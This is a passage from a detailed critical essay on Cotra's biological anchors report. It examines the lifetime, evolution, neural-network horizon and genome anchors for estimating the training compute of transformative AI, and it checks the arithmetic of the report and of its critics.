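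It is also unclear how much data a child receives. In the comments on Cotra's *Two-year update*, one reader estimated that the senses deliver about a million bits a second, or 10¹⁵ bits in a billion seconds, of which perhaps 10¹⁰ are language. GPT-3's training text comes to at most 6 × 10¹² bits, if a token carries no more than 20. That is about 600 times as much data as a person receives if only language is counted, but less than a hundredth as much if all sensory data is included. Another reader asked how people could then be the more efficient learners. The first reader answered that sensory data is highly redundant, and gave the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood. Her case suggests that the larger count overstates how much data a mind needs, though she is only one example and her sense of touch was intact.

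In another comment, a reader questioned whether needing a lot of data is a defect. An animal can double its training data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. Brains may therefore be larger than they would need to be if data were plentiful, and a developer who can supply more data might match a brain's performance using a smaller network and less computation. The reader who had cited Keller disagreed, arguing that a larger network learns faster from new data and that this is most of what people mean by intelligence.

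Cotra also relied on a brief comparison by Christiano of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human technologies tended to be 10 to 1,000 times worse in energy use and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost. A solar panel, for example, converts sunlight more efficiently than a leaf but is far more expensive to make. Cotra thought a lifetime of learning was more like manufacturing a brain than running one, so she leaned towards the manufacturing range. The analogy is loose, but the estimate depends heavily on it, since the middle of the energy range would give a factor of 100 and the middle of the manufacturing range 10,000.

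The history of flight suggests that the penalty could be much smaller. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that early aeroplanes had been held back by engines with too little power for their weight, and had a research assistant collect figures to check. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, although aeroplanes used energy much less efficiently than birds. If computation matters to thinking in the way that power-to-weight ratio matters to flight, developers might need little more of it than a person uses. Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence. It is a single case, and nobody knows whether computation is the corresponding variable.

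Another of Cotra's arguments comes from the anchors based on neural networks. A model ten times larger needs more data as well as more computation per second, so training it takes roughly a hundred times as much computation. This argument fits the lifetime anchor poorly, since by Cotra's own account that anchor makes no direct assumption about model size.

### The efficient-markets cut

Even with the factor of 1,000, the lifetime anchor implied a substantial probability that companies could already afford to train a transformative model. AlphaStar's training run, the largest of 2019, used about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. At that price per FLOP, one lifetime of computation would have cost $10 million and a thousand lifetimes $10 billion. Cotra reasoned that if a transformative model cost so little to train, some company would probably have trained one already, or at least a model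 with a massive economic effect.

She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero, left probabilities above 10²⁷ FLOP unchanged, and reduced those in between by a penalty that shrank evenly with each order of magnitude. A requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP kept half its original probability, and the bare lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP kept a quarter.

This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability, all of it from below the old median of 10²⁷ FLOP. The new median is therefore the 65th percentile of the old distribution, which Epoch AI gives as about 10²⁸ FLOP, or 10,000 lifetimes. Cotra also counted the lost probability against the anchor when she gave it a credence of 5%. She described the loss as almost a factor of two, but losing 30% is a factor of only 1.4.

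People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected that she overestimated how efficient markets are. In the AXRP interview she conceded that she was "sort of" ruling out their view in advance, though not absolutely. She did not claim that markets never miss anything, but she thought a price of $1 million was very unlikely. At $30 billion, she was indifferent about whether somebody would have done it already.

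The inference is much stronger at the bottom of the range than at the top. Researchers had trained many models on many tasks with up to about 10²³ FLOP, and the models kept needing more practice than people do. Nobody had tried a training run above a few times 10²³ FLOP. The absence of a transformative model at that scale shows only that companies did not expect such a run to be profitable, and in 2020 they had little evidence to judge by. The paper on scaling laws that Cotra relied on came out that year and covered language models with up to a billion weights, a tiny fraction of the number she thought a transformative model would need.

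Her definition of the training requirement weakens the inference further, because it allows researchers two to five years to work out a design. The requirement could have been 10²⁵ FLOP in 2020 without anyone finishing a model until 2025.

Cotra also argued from continuity that a transformative model that took little computation to train would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30% without intermediate stages, and that technologies rarely arrive that way. This argument does not depend on companies having guessed correctly what larger training runs would do, but it does assume that AI would have passed through those stages before 2020 rather than in the few years after.

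Later events support part of the cut but weaken the case for another part. PaLM used two and a half lifetimes of computation in 2022 and had nothing like the effect of the Industrial Revolution, which is more direct evidence against the lowest values than any argument about markets. But developers also moved quickly into the range that Cotra had discounted. Astral Codex Ten reports that the physical compute in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies already knew in 2020 what larger runs were worth. The reduced probability between about 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP was much less well supported than the zero probability below 10²³.

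### What a child is born with

The factor of 1,000 also has to account for whatever babies have before they start to learn. They may be born with some grasp of what faces look like, how languages are structured, and how one object is separate from another. Researchers would have to find out by trial and error how to build this into a network, or use more computation to train the network until it catches up. Cotra assumes this adds a modest amount of computation. If evolution did most of the training and childhood is only the last stage, the added amount could be enormous.

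One commenter on the *Two-year update* took roughly that view and compared the newborn brain to a pre-trained network. Another replied that the genome is too small for that. It holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, much of which must describe the ordinary machinery of cells. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so even the entire genome would supply less than one bit for every 10,000 of them, which is too little to encode a finished set of synapse strengths.

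Evolution may have been more like the setup for a training run. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, that divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem starts much like an untrained network and learns from experience during the animal's life. The essay's author had earlier proposed that evolution also built many specific cost functions, the measures of error that training tries to reduce, to make different parts of the cortex learn what the animal needs. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines?* similarly holds that most of the human brain learns its "weights" over a lifetime. If this is right, childhood is a complete training run for the synapses, but it begins with a learning rule and goals that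 evolution had already found.

The small size of the genome does not mean that finding those takes little computation. Guessing a ten-digit code can take ten billion tries. Cotra made a related point in the AXRP interview when the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether psychologists' debate over inborn knowledge could help choose between the lifetime and evolution anchors. She said that evolution may have hard-coded efficient learning itself. People could then acquire nearly all their knowledge from experience, but a developer would still need the learning algorithm before one lifetime's computation was enough. She had deliberately avoided the psychological literature because she expected it to be a "huge mess".

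Kokotajlo argues that evolution would have built in instincts even if an AI developer could do without them. A longer childhood gives an animal more chances to be eaten, and a bigger brain uses more energy and makes birth harder, so animals were better off being born with some of what extra training could have taught them. Other instincts may exist to make animals reproduce and contribute little to intelligence. Finding instincts in babies is therefore poor evidence that AI needs them.

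Kokotajlo does think there could be a good argument from data efficiency, if it showed both that transformative AI needs to learn as efficiently as people do and that developers will not soon achieve this. He sketches one based on jobs such as running a company or designing chips, where a slow learner would make expensive mistakes and the world would change before it had enough practice. Networks become more efficient as they grow, but on the trend in his sketch they would still lag behind people after growing by a few orders of magnitude. He was not persuaded by this argument, because he had not checked its claims, some seemed false to him, and he suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes would need the energy efficiency of birds. The comparison shows that such arguments can fail, but gives no particular reason to think that this one does.

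Cotra saw two main ways for the lifetime anchor to be right. A model using a thousandth of the brain's computation or less might be enough, if it could learn from feedback every few seconds. Or researchers might discover within two to five years how to train a large model on far less data than machine learning trends implied. She thought both unlikely. The second would mean designing in a few years the kind of learning algorithm that natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to reach. The evolution anchor is an attempt to estimate how much computation that search took.

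## Estimating the computation of evolution

Cotra estimates the computation of evolution by multiplying the time since the first neurons appeared, the number of animals alive at any moment, and the computing speed of each animal's nervous system:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The result is 10¹⁷ times her total for one human lifetime. She writes that she spent less time on this anchor than on any other, and that more research could easily improve the inputs.

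### The three factors

The length of time is the most certain of the three. Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first neurons to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds. She then rounds this up to a billion years, or 3.2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, a difference that hardly matters at this scale.

The estimated number of animals depends almost entirely on the number of nematodes, a group of small worms. Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there* gives a range of 10²⁰ to 10²² nematodes alive today. Cotra uses the middle of that range and assumes that tiny animals were about as numerous throughout the period, an assumption that nobody can check.

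She bases her speed estimate on the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 7,500 synapses. Her figure of 10⁴ FLOP/s is therefore slightly more than one FLOP per synapse per second. Applying Carlsmith's low and high assumptions for human synapses to the worm would give a range of 750 to 750,000 FLOP/s.

The product is about 10³⁹ FLOP with every factor at its lowest value and about 2 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP with every factor at its highest.

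Cotra lets nematodes stand for all animals because seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP every second, slightly less than the 10²⁵ she gets for nematodes, and because there were no people for most of evolutionary history. Insects are a stronger objection to this choice. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) counted neurons instead of animals. They gave each of 10¹⁹ insects the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, added a factor of ten for other creatures, and got 10²⁵ neurons. Cotra's nematodes, with about 300 neurons each, have 3 × 10²³ in total.

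The insect population seems about right. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* cites a 2023 estimate of 10¹⁹ arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, in soil alone. But Shulman and Bostrom chose the fruit fly as a high estimate of neurons per insect, and say that most small insects may have only a few thousand. Insects would then have fewer neurons in total than nematodes. Leaving insects out probably makes Cotra's total too low by an order of magnitude or so at most.

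The choice of neuron model makes a much larger difference. Cotra's figures imply about 30 FLOP/s per neuron, while Shulman and Bostrom use 1,000 for an extremely simple model and 1.2 million for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Over a billion years, their 10²⁵ neurons would take 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP with the simple model and 4 × 10⁴⁷ with Hodgkin–Huxley. Also modelling the neuron's branches would add three or four orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to complete the simulation in a year. The lower figure looks like an error, because their stated inputs give about 10³⁴.

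### Counting more than neurons

Most critics of the 10⁴¹ figure accept its assumptions about worms but object to counting only neurons. During a 2023 mentorship programme, Ahuja and Schmidt collected these objections and added their own estimate in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. The table compares these with Cotra's estimate and one based on DNA.

| What the estimate counts | Arithmetic | Total |
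|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹⁶ s × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| One simulated world, in addition to the neurons | 10¹⁶ s × 5 × 10¹¹ to 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP extra |
| Atoms | 10¹⁶ s × 10¹⁰ people × 10²⁸ atoms each × 10⁶ for everything else × 1 FLOP/s | 10⁶⁰ FLOP |
| DNA being transcribed | 10¹⁶ s × 5 × 10³⁷ bases × 30 a second | 10⁵⁵ operations |
| The Earth's energy, with deductions from the physical limit | 10⁹ years × 10³⁶ FLOP a year | 10⁴⁵ FLOP |
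| The Earth's energy, at a human body's efficiency | Energy ÷ energy per FLOP | 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP |

The simulated world is a response to an objection by the forecaster Nuño Sempere. What a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings too. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares this to AlphaGo, which needs a Go board as well as a network. As an example of a world that takes little computation, he mentions the video game Minecraft, which runs on about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the computation for a billion years of Minecraft, and for a billion years on a supercomputer that had simulated the atmosphere. Even the supercomputer estimate, the larger of the two, adds only four trillionths to Cotra's total. It is also too high, because that machine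 simulated a day of weather in 25 minutes, so a billion years of weather would take about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

These estimates make the environment's computation negligible only if all the animals can share one coarse simulation. A weather model doesn't represent anything as small as the soil around a worm. If each of the 10²¹ worms needed its own instance of Minecraft, the environment would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, far more than the neurons. In an intermediate case, simulating the environment at 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per square metre of the Earth's surface would take 10²⁵ FLOP/s and double Cotra's total. The environment could therefore add anywhere from a negligible amount to more than seven orders of magnitude, depending on how much detail animals need in order to evolve intelligence.

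Sempere left that question open. He suggested finding the least detailed simulated world in which natural selection could still produce intelligence, then working out how much computation it would take to run. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the first step without getting far. They also came to doubt that it was worth doing, because a simplified world would only give a guess at what evolution could have required, not an estimate of what it did require. Shulman and Bostrom expect that an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would evolve intelligence more efficiently than a faithful copy of nature.

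The atom count comes from the blogger Meandering Moose, who argued that a true upper bound has to model molecules because natural selection acts on DNA. Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of 10⁶ arbitrary and one FLOP per atom per second far too low. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so even one FLOP per atom per step would give 10⁷⁵. The calculation shows how large the estimate can get, but there is no reason to think intelligence depends on the position of every atom.

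DNA is a more serious candidate, because Cotra suspects that for the earliest animals it might take more computation to simulate than the nervous system. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) calculates that living things could perform about 10³⁹ "nucleotide operations" a second if they transcribed all their DNA at once. Each operation copies one base into RNA, and nobody knows how many FLOP that is worth. The rate is also much higher than occurs in nature. It assumes a separate copying enzyme for every base, although one enzyme covers dozens of bases, and even in actively growing *E. coli* only about a quarter of the genes are in use. Animals have less than 1% of the world's DNA, so counting only theirs reduces the total from 10⁵⁵ to about 10⁵³.

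### Checking the energy budget

The forecaster Ege Erdil looked for a limit that does not depend on which parts of nature matter. He applied the idea behind Carlsmith's limit method to the energy supply of the whole Earth. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP as a figure big enough to be safe. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps:

- The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year.
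- Erasing one bit at 3 kelvin takes at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, by the Landauer limit, so the budget covers about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year.
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which removes two orders of magnitude.
- Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three.
- Real physical systems use far more energy than the limit, which removes four or five.
- Most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution, which removes two or three.

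The deductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. That leaves 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ FLOP a year, or 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶ over a billion years. Erdil's figure is near the top of this range.

The temperature step is straightforward because the limit is proportional to temperature. The last deduction is also reasonable, though it may be too small, since photosynthesis stores only about a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and animals get a fraction of that. The deduction for inefficiency is doubtful. According to *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017), cells assembling proteins use only about ten times the Landauer minimum for each amino acid. If that kind of molecular work counts as computation, the deduction should be one order of magnitude instead of four or five. The energy method therefore still depends partly on what counts as computation.

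Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the bound by replacing the Landauer limit with the energy a person uses per FLOP. They assumed that people do more computation per joule than the Earth does on average. *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, the spreadsheet behind their estimate, divides the available energy by the energy used per FLOP. They report upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the whole body's energy and 6 × 10⁴⁰ using only the brain's. Both are close to Cotra's 10⁴¹, so an unrelated method seems to confirm that figure.

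The arithmetic in their text does not support it, however. A person uses about 100 joules a second, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The Earth's energy budget over a billion years is 4 × 10³³ joules. The product is 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP, about two million times their result. Dividing by a thousand to exclude energy that life never captures would still leave a figure about 2,000 times theirs, and the text does not explain the remaining difference. Ahuja and Schmidt posted the work as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked, and its agreement with Cotra should carry little weight until someone accounts for the discrepancy.

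Energy calculations are also limited in what they can prove because, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself. The atom count is an extreme example. It gives 10⁶⁰ FLOP to simulate a planet whose energy, on Erdil's figures, supports only 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

### Whether the Earth was lucky

All of these totals are for a single planet where evolution produced human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom ask how anyone could tell whether that was easy. Whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it arose. Because of this observation selection effect, we can't rule out that Earth was extraordinarily lucky, in which case a second run of evolution with the same computation would probably fail.

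Erdil's correction for the chance of success is much smaller than dividing the total by that chance, because one long run is more likely to succeed than many short ones of the same total length. If one planet in 10²⁰ succeeds, dividing would raise 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10⁶¹. Erdil uses a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. With *N* steps, the chance of completing all of them in time *T* is proportional to *T* to the power *N*, as long as the chance is small.

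Erdil infers from Hanson's estimate of how far apart alien civilisations arise that each planet has a chance of about one in 10²⁰ of producing one. If evolution must pass ten hard steps, running it for 100 times as long multiplies that chance by 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, which makes success roughly as likely as failure, so the correction is only two orders of magnitude. In general, the correction for *N* hard steps is about 20/*N* orders of magnitude, which is a little over three for six steps, nearly seven for three steps, and 20 for a single step. Ahuja and Schmidt give Hanson's plausible range as three to twelve steps and put Erdil's correction at no more than six orders of magnitude.

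The correction may also be zero. In Hanson's model, the hard steps on a successful planet are on average evenly spaced, and the time left before the planet becomes uninhabitable is about as long as one of the gaps. The Earth has hundreds of millions of years left, whereas the change from apes to humans took only a few million, which is too quick for a hard step. If the important part of intelligence evolved during that change, no correction is necessary. Erdil was not sure that it did. He also worried that in an infinite universe there is no limit to how many planets could have failed for each one that succeeded. The idea of hard steps goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) describes recent research suggesting that the steps may be less improbable than Carter's argument implies.

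The selection effect guarantees only that we find one intelligent lineage, our own, so other clever animals are useful evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from humans, as did crows and elephants, whose common ancestors with us lived more recently. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving those abilities probably did not take unusual luck. Luck could still have been needed to evolve the nervous system, which all these animals inherited, or to get from those abilities to human intelligence, which happened only once. In slides on the same argument, Shulman adds that the brain of the ancestor we share with octopuses may have been unusually easy to extend.

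How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of some kind. The success of evolution on Earth is then no evidence that it was easy, and only clues like the octopus are evidence. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Easy evolution produces far more observers, so this rule multiplies its odds relative to hard evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and almost eliminates the worry. Shulman and Bostrom are uneasy about drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The rule also implies that anyone who gives even the slightest chance to there being infinitely many observers like themselves should be certain that there are.

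### Why engineers might need less

An engineer trying to produce intelligence could skip much of what natural selection did, because selection was not directed at that goal. Shulman and Bostrom mention the endless contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that always kill their carriers but keep recurring. In a very dangerous environment, animals die before they can benefit from learning. Cotra adds that populations were as large as their habitats could feed, which is probably far larger than a search for intelligence needs, and that survival is a noisy test of ability. An engineer could also test a creature's competence without simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom found no good way to estimate the total saving, and say it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

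The training method may save more computation. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an objection by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. The only feedback in natural selection is whether an animal left descendants, whereas the usual way of training a neural network calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error.

Experience with machine learning supports the same conclusion. At 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the computation used to train AlphaStar equals a hundredth of a second of evolution. Cotra observes that if developers were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish, but it could play StarCraft II. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4, whose 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about two seconds of evolution. This somewhat overstates the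 efficiency of GPT-4's training, since it learned from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved.

Ahuja and Schmidt summarise a review of Cotra's report in which Jennifer Lin argues that engineers could be worse off than evolution, because evolution searched a much larger space of designs than the algorithms of 2020 can. Brains have more complicated wiring, with signals running forwards and backwards, and their structure changes during life. If none of the designs that developers can search is capable of general intelligence, even a search using 10⁴¹ FLOP will fail.

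Lin proposed measuring the space that evolution searched and calculating how much computation various search methods would need, with brute force as the upper bound. That bound is useless for genomes, because the number of possible genomes the size of the human one has nearly two billion digits. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate that only 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Evolution evidently produced humans after trying only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes, but nobody knows how much of that efficiency was due to the kind of designs it was searching.

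### Whether 10⁴¹ FLOP is an upper bound

Literally rerunning evolution could take more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, because that estimate leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings and assumes that one run would be enough.

Cotra uses the evolution estimate as a level of computation that would probably be enough for developers who are free to use better methods. She gives about a 10% chance that they would need more, thinks 25% would be defensible, and does not see how anyone could justify 50%. One of her reasons is that the estimate is almost 20 orders of magnitude more computation than anyone could afford in 2020. That much computation could train a model far larger than the brain on far more data than existing trends suggest. Most experts who doubt that machine learning will lead to transformative AI have never considered a training run of that size.

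She also left the figure unadjusted, although she multiplied the lifetime total by 1,000. She believed that developers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways, which would be a reason to lower the figure. But she knew that counting only neurons might make the total too low, and she called leaving it alone "an easy fudge" to compensate. The two errors pull in opposite directions, but nobody has shown that they are similar in size, and estimates of each range from almost nothing to many orders of magnitude.

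A commenter on Erdil's post wanted to drop the anchor, arguing that a theory based on evolution's computation would never have predicted the success of deep learning. Erdil replied that the report treats the figure as an upper bound, not as its central estimate. He added that a decade in which training runs grew by six or seven orders of magnitude was not strong evidence against a requirement of about 10⁴⁰ FLOP. He is right that success on many tasks does not rule out a very high requirement for the hardest ones. But the success of deep learning does make it more likely that developers will need less computation than evolution did, which supports treating evolution's computation as an upper bound.

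The best reason to accept the bound is therefore that machine learning has matched some products of evolution with a tiny fraction of the computation. This would support a bound of 10³⁹ or 10⁴³ FLOP about as well as one of 10⁴¹, so a more accurate count of nematodes would do little to strengthen the case for the bound.

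## Turning a biological figure into a training requirement

The lifetime and evolution totals are already in FLOP, so Cotra could compare them directly with a training run. The brain's speed is a rate, so turning it into a training requirement takes an assumption about how much experience a model of that speed would need. Cotra uses the same formula for this step in four of her six anchors, to which she assigns a combined 75% of her credence.

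### The formula

Cotra calculates the training requirement as

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵃ

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. For a language model that is three or four words. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person, and uses a thousand times as much computation per second of clock time to do it, has the same F.
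- P is the number of weights in the network.
- K × Pᵃ is the number of training examples that a network with P weights needs. Cotra based the two constants on theory and on the data needs of existing networks, with central values of about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for *a*.
- H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each example. Epoch AI describes it as roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.

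Her central value for F is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain. She derived P, the number of weights, from F. Most networks in 2020 used 1 to 100 FLOP per weight in each forward pass, which is one run of the network on an input. She expected a transformative model working at human speed to need 0.1 to 10 forward passes a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, for example, and their reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds imply 4 to 10 actions a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per weight per second, so a model with an F of 10¹⁶ would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ weights. Researchers would prefer designs with fewer weights, because those need less data, so she chose one weight for every 30 FLOP per subjective second. This gives 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, which is within the range of estimates for the number of synapses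 in the brain.

With a horizon of 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds, the calculation is:

1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)⁰·⁸ ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples

10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra's median for this horizon is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about a seventh as much. The same multiplication gives 2 × 10³² FLOP for a horizon of 32 seconds, where she has 10³¹, and 2 × 10³⁸ for a horizon of one year, where she has 10³⁸. The results can differ because she gave each input a probability distribution instead of a single value, and the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians when the distributions are skewed. Epoch AI's summary lists 10³² and 10³⁷ for the shortest and longest horizons, each a factor of ten away from the figure in Cotra's text, and none of these medians is reliable to better than an order of magnitude.

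### Why errors in the brain's speed almost double

Because Cotra ties P to F, the brain's speed enters the formula twice. A model ten times larger uses ten times as much computation per second of experience and needs about six times as many examples (10⁰·⁸), so the training requirement grows as F × F⁰·⁸, or F¹·⁸.

An error of one order of magnitude in the brain's speed becomes 1.8 orders of magnitude in the training requirement, so Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude becomes 7.2. At a horizon of 8.8 hours, a brain speed of 10¹³ FLOP/s leads to a requirement of 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, and a speed of 10¹⁷ leads to 8 × 10³⁸. If Carlsmith's errors are independent, the range narrows to 2.4 orders of magnitude, which still becomes 4.3 in the training requirement. Under the lifetime anchor, an error in the brain's speed changes the requirement by the same factor.

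The link between F and P depends on how people happen to design networks. Cotra mentions Google's GShard, a "mixture-of-experts" model that uses only a small fraction of its weights in each forward pass, so it can have far more weights for the same F. Without the link, an error in F would not be amplified, but the forecaster would have to estimate the number of weights separately.

### The allowance for inefficient design

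Cotra set F at ten times the brain's speed because she expected networks designed with the methods of 2020 to need more computation than a brain for the same work. She based this allowance partly on Christiano's comparison of human technologies with natural ones, which she also used for the lifetime anchor.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes a 2026 objection from David Schneider-Joseph that most of the comparisons, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. He argues that they would have given much the same allowance twenty years earlier or later. The allowance he cites is about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one, which is larger than the one order of magnitude Cotra applied to the central value of F.

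The objection is good because Cotra lowers the requirement for each year after 2020 as algorithms improve. If the same reasoning would have produced the same gap in 2000, when algorithms were much worse, the reductions start from a level that nobody has measured. One comparison does depend on the year, the one between the brain and a V100 chip, but it concerns energy use, not algorithms.

Cotra had one rough check on the level in 2020. Her framework implied that the models of the time should be substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she thought this was not obviously inconsistent with what they could do. But nobody has a scale for comparing language models with animals, so it is hard to see what result would have been inconsistent.

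The allowance is part of F, so the formula amplifies it too. Removing it would cut the training requirement by a factor of about 60, and raising it to 2.5 orders of magnitude would increase the requirement about 500-fold.

### Horizon length

Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Someone balancing a pole on one hand finds out within a second whether a movement helped, but someone running a company may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. In the formula, a model that gets feedback once a year needs about 30 million times as much computation as one that gets it every second, if both need the same number of examples.

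She divided the range into three neural-network anchors, each covering three orders of magnitude and each treating every order of magnitude within it as equally likely:

- **Short horizon:** 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a median of 32 seconds and a training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP.
- **Medium horizon:** 1,000 to a million seconds (about 12 days), with a median of 8.8 hours and a requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.
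- **Long horizon:** a million to a billion seconds (32 years), with a median of about a year and a requirement of 10³⁸ FLOP.

The three anchors use the same brain estimate and the same number of weights. Changing only how long the model runs before getting feedback moves the median requirement by seven orders of magnitude, about the width of Carlsmith's range.

Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from the premise that a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar jobs or fields of research about as efficiently as a person does. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, learns far less efficiently and had not improved dramatically in decades. She therefore expected developers to use it for "meta-learning", which means training a network until it develops a better learning process of its own. Natural selection produced such a process in animals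 by favoring designs that did well over a generation of months or years. Telling which of two networks is the better learner might take a similar amount of experience. In 2020, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, but her impression was that these were tasks a person would already understand and could finish in under a minute.

She also listed ways in which developers might avoid such long waits:

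- People can judge an action before its consequences arrive. Adults reward children for brushing their teeth without waiting decades to see the benefit, and human raters can do the same for a model. A model can also imitate recorded human behaviour.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a good decision, and then train on the result. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in roughly this way.
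- Skills learned on short problems may carry over to longer ones, as the rules of arithmetic do.
- The part of a task that takes a long time to learn may be simple. OpenAI Five learned to beat people at Dota 2 with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty. Its fast combat tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

Cotra expected the tools and experience for these methods to take years to build, and thought the methods were more likely to reduce the horizon to minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her model leaves out this change because it keeps the probability of each horizon fixed over time.

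A real training run would mix examples of different lengths, and H is their average. Cotra uses a simple rule to illustrate how unstable that average can be. A fraction *q* of the examples last one second, the same fraction of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on, with each length ten times the previous one, up to a billion seconds. The average is 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2 and 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8.

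The average changes about 150,000-fold because the longest examples dominate it. With *q* at 0.2, about 13% of examples last 32 years, and they make up almost all of the total time. With *q* at 0.8, about one in two million lasts that long, but those examples still make up more than half of the total. An estimate of H therefore depends on how rare the longest examples can be, and nobody had data on that for a transformative task.

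### The genome anchor

The genome anchor uses the same formula and F, but Cotra assumes one weight for each of the human genome's 750 million bytes, about 400,000 times fewer than in the other three anchors. She reasons that natural selection searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, a much smaller search than one among all possible brains, and that researchers might be able to do something similar. She also assumes that developers are looking for an ability that evolution selected for over generations, so the horizon is 1 to 32 years. The median requirement is 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

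This anchor uses the genome to set P, so the brain's speed enters the formula only once and the anchor does not amplify errors in the speed estimate. The genome's size is also well known, but it is uncertain whether the number of bytes in a genome is related to the number of weights in a network.

Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design a network that worked like a genome. Each weight would have to take part in millions of operations per time step instead of 1 to 100, and designing it might require knowing how genes direct brain growth. She found it more plausible to use the genome as a guide to how many long examples an ordinary network needs. Most of the network's training could then use short examples, with perhaps one very long example for each byte of the genome.

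She argued against both versions by comparing training costs. She estimated that a network able to master a new video game in about an hour would need 3 billion weights and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. This would have cost about $200 million in 2020, which could explain why nobody had done it. Using the mouse genome, which is about the same size as ours, she calculated that a genome-based training requirement would bring the cost down to $2.25 million, in which case somebody should already have succeeded.

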